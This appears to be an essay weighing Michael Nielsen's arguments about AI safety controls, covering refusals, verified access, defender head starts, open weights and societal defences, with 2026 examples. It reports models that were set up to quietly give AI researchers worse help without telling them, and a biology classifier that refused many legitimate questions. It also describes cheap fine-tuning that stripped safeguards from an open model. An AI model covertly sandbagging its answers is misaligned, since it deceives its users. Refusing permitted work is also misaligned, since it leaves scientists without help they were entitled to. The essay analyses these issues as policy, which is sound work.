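Nielsen doesn't deny that control matters, but he argues that one more person working on alignment adds little because the market will always pay for plenty of it. His own account of markets gives a reason to doubt this. He says that companies handle safety well when failures harm their customers immediately, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. They handle it badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Customers notice an offensive chatbot and leave, so companies have a reason to fix it. But if a system behaves well until it controls a power grid, the harm appears late, as with asbestos, so companies may do too little of the alignment work that matters most.

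Guardrails could also be worth having even if they eventually fail, because they buy time for defences. Suppose a dangerous ability would have become freely available at time T if nobody had worked on alignment. Alignment work brings the ability forward by a, and guardrails then keep it from most people for a further period g. It becomes freely available at

T − a + g

and defenders gain time whenever g is larger than a. For ChatGPT, the two men's estimates of the speed-up ranged from one week to sixteen. Nobody has a good figure for g, which ends when someone builds, steals or releases an equally capable model without guardrails. Nielsen expects it to be brief, and expects a to keep growing as each generation of models becomes easier to sell. The sum also leaves out how well anyone uses the time. Six extra months would help a great deal if people spent them improving vaccines, and hardly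 at all if they spent them building the next model.

### What each control assumes

Companies and governments have several ways to limit what people can do with AI-produced understanding. All but the last depend on someone being able to separate what is harmful from what is useful.

| Control | What has to be separable | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests from useful ones | Researchers in neighbouring subjects |
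| Verified access | Trustworthy users from the rest | People without a recognised employer |
| Early access for defenders | The time when defenders and attackers get the same knowledge | Everyone who has to wait |
| Limits on open weights | Harmful knowledge from the rest, before release | People who need to run or modify a model themselves |
| Protection built into society | Nothing | Taxpayers, builders and anyone under surveillance |

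### Refusing some requests

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that smaller AI models called classifiers check what users ask, and when one detects a restricted subject, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, which reduced these substitutions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Far fewer questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework now trigger it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do, and the company says that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

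The improvement suggests that most of the blocked questions could have been separated from the dangerous ones, but the first classifier was too crude to do it. Better sorting won't help with the rest, because an honest researcher and a poisoner could send identically worded requests. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

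Software has a more natural dividing line, between understanding a flaw and exploiting it. The rules in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) allow finding flaws but not building exploits. These rules can still hinder legitimate security work, since a researcher sometimes has to build an exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious.

A new model can also be less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model in the weeks before its November release. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so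 the weakness probably wouldn't have put the public at risk, but only because OpenAI didn't rely on the model's training alone.

A scientist who is openly refused help can look for it elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets worse answers may abandon a good idea or publish a wrong result. Anthropic had set up its new models to detect work on developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and said it would make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

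### Checking who is asking

When a researcher and a poisoner could make the same request, a company can try to screen users instead of requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only members of the company's access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos. Both versions retain the same knowledge, unlike in the experiments that delete knowledge from one version of a model.

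Setting up such a programme takes time. In late August, more than two months after Fable 5's launch, *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had joined a life-sciences programme Anthropic was developing with the American government. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those in biology and chemistry, whom the best model could have helped most with new treatments, still had to use the weaker Opus models.

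People with excellent credentials have also done harm. A. Q. Khan and Aum Shinrikyo's Seiichi Endo might have passed a check on their training. Verification probably works better against the larger number of people who have no plausible reason to ask, but it also shuts out some people with a plausible reason, such as volunteer maintainers of open-source software who have no employer to vouch for them.

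### Giving defenders a head start

Companies can accept that attackers will eventually get the same knowledge and try to get it to defenders first. In May 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and American government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that advanced AI "should meaningfully advantage those defenders".

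Whether a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can turn knowledge into protection. In software, AI has so far found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. Protection is likely to take even longer in biology, because a vaccine needs trials and factories. A few months could be long enough to patch a browser but too short to protect a population from a new virus.

The head start also disappears if a competitor releases a similar model. Everyone outside the programme has to wait, including defenders nobody thought to invite. A hospital in a country with no partner in the programme may be just as exposed to a pandemic as one in the United States.

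### Limiting open weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer refuse their requests, check who they are or withdraw the model. Removing dangerous knowledge before release might still help, but users can put some of it back. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, then released the model and its training code openly, warning that further training might get round the exclusion. Nielsen says excluding the viruses "isn't a serious approach to safety", partly because companies developing gene therapies have a strong commercial reason to put them back.

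He also cites Kevin Esvelt's group, which in 2023 further trained an open language model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful about pandemic agents. The group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models, however well safeguarded, would enable more people to acquire such agents. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on open models are cheap to remove. The prediction about more capable models needs more support, because the laboratory trial of 2025 showed that people can get a lot of written help and still not finish the work.

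Nielsen nevertheless supports open weights for the most advanced models, though with low confidence. Outsiders can test an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, whose testers either work for the company or depend on it for limited access. Some legitimate users also need open weights, such as a hospital that can't send patients' records to an AI company, or a researcher studying how a model works internally.

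A company that restricts its own model may still help improve open ones. Six weeks after explaining why Fable 5 still blocked molecular design, Anthropic published code that made more than 30 open biology models faster. Anthropic may have a good reason to treat these models differently, since they were already public and scientists use them to develop drugs. But restricting one model achieves less when the alternatives become faster and cheaper to run.

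### Building protection into society

Societies let almost anyone buy matches. They reduce the danger of fire through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't be used for arson. Nielsen calls the equivalent for AI "external alignment", which means making the world outside the system safe. It doesn't require anyone to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, and it would still work if every AI model lost its guardrails.

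Nielsen's biological examples are speculative. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that would detect a new threat and adjust people's immune systems in real time. Nielsen also notes that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs very roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco. He suggests that rich societies could probably afford to protect their buildings if outbreaks became common enough.

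For example, organizations are already replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. Once they finish, knowing how to break the old methods will matter less. The work has taken ten years so far and was unfinished in December 2026, whereas an AI model rewrote the code of 30 biology programs in four weeks.

This control interferes least with research, because scientists can still study whatever they like. But it costs more than the others, and no single company has much reason to pay for it. It may also fail completely against some threats. For example, secure buildings would do little about a mirror bacterium that was killing crops and spreading through soil.

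### Who holds the power

In June 2026, access to AI quickly became a political decision in the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards, a directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

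The ban lasted for weeks. After it ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, with some reason given what Mythos Preview could do. But nationality is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm, and the rule took the models away from many people who intended none.

Nielsen suggests asking whether any given safety work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. Verified access and early access for defenders may well prevent some attacks, but they do badly on this test because they let a few companies, or the government that supervises them, decide who gets the best tools for science and defence. Open weights do better, though Nielsen notes that they still concentrate power among people with technical skill.

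To sort users, a company also has to monitor them. In September Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). A company can hardly find such accounts without examining what people ask, and most of the people it examines will be innocent. Society-wide defences often depend on surveillance too. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can limit surveillance, including in nuclear inspections, where a physical zero-knowledge proof could let an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Nobody has a comparable method for detecting a weapons project in a conversation while learning nothing else about the user.

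Outsiders can check how companies use this power only if they get access themselves, and that access is often brief. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days before it delivered its preliminary findings. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), so its access had not ended, but it evidently depended on the companies' consent.
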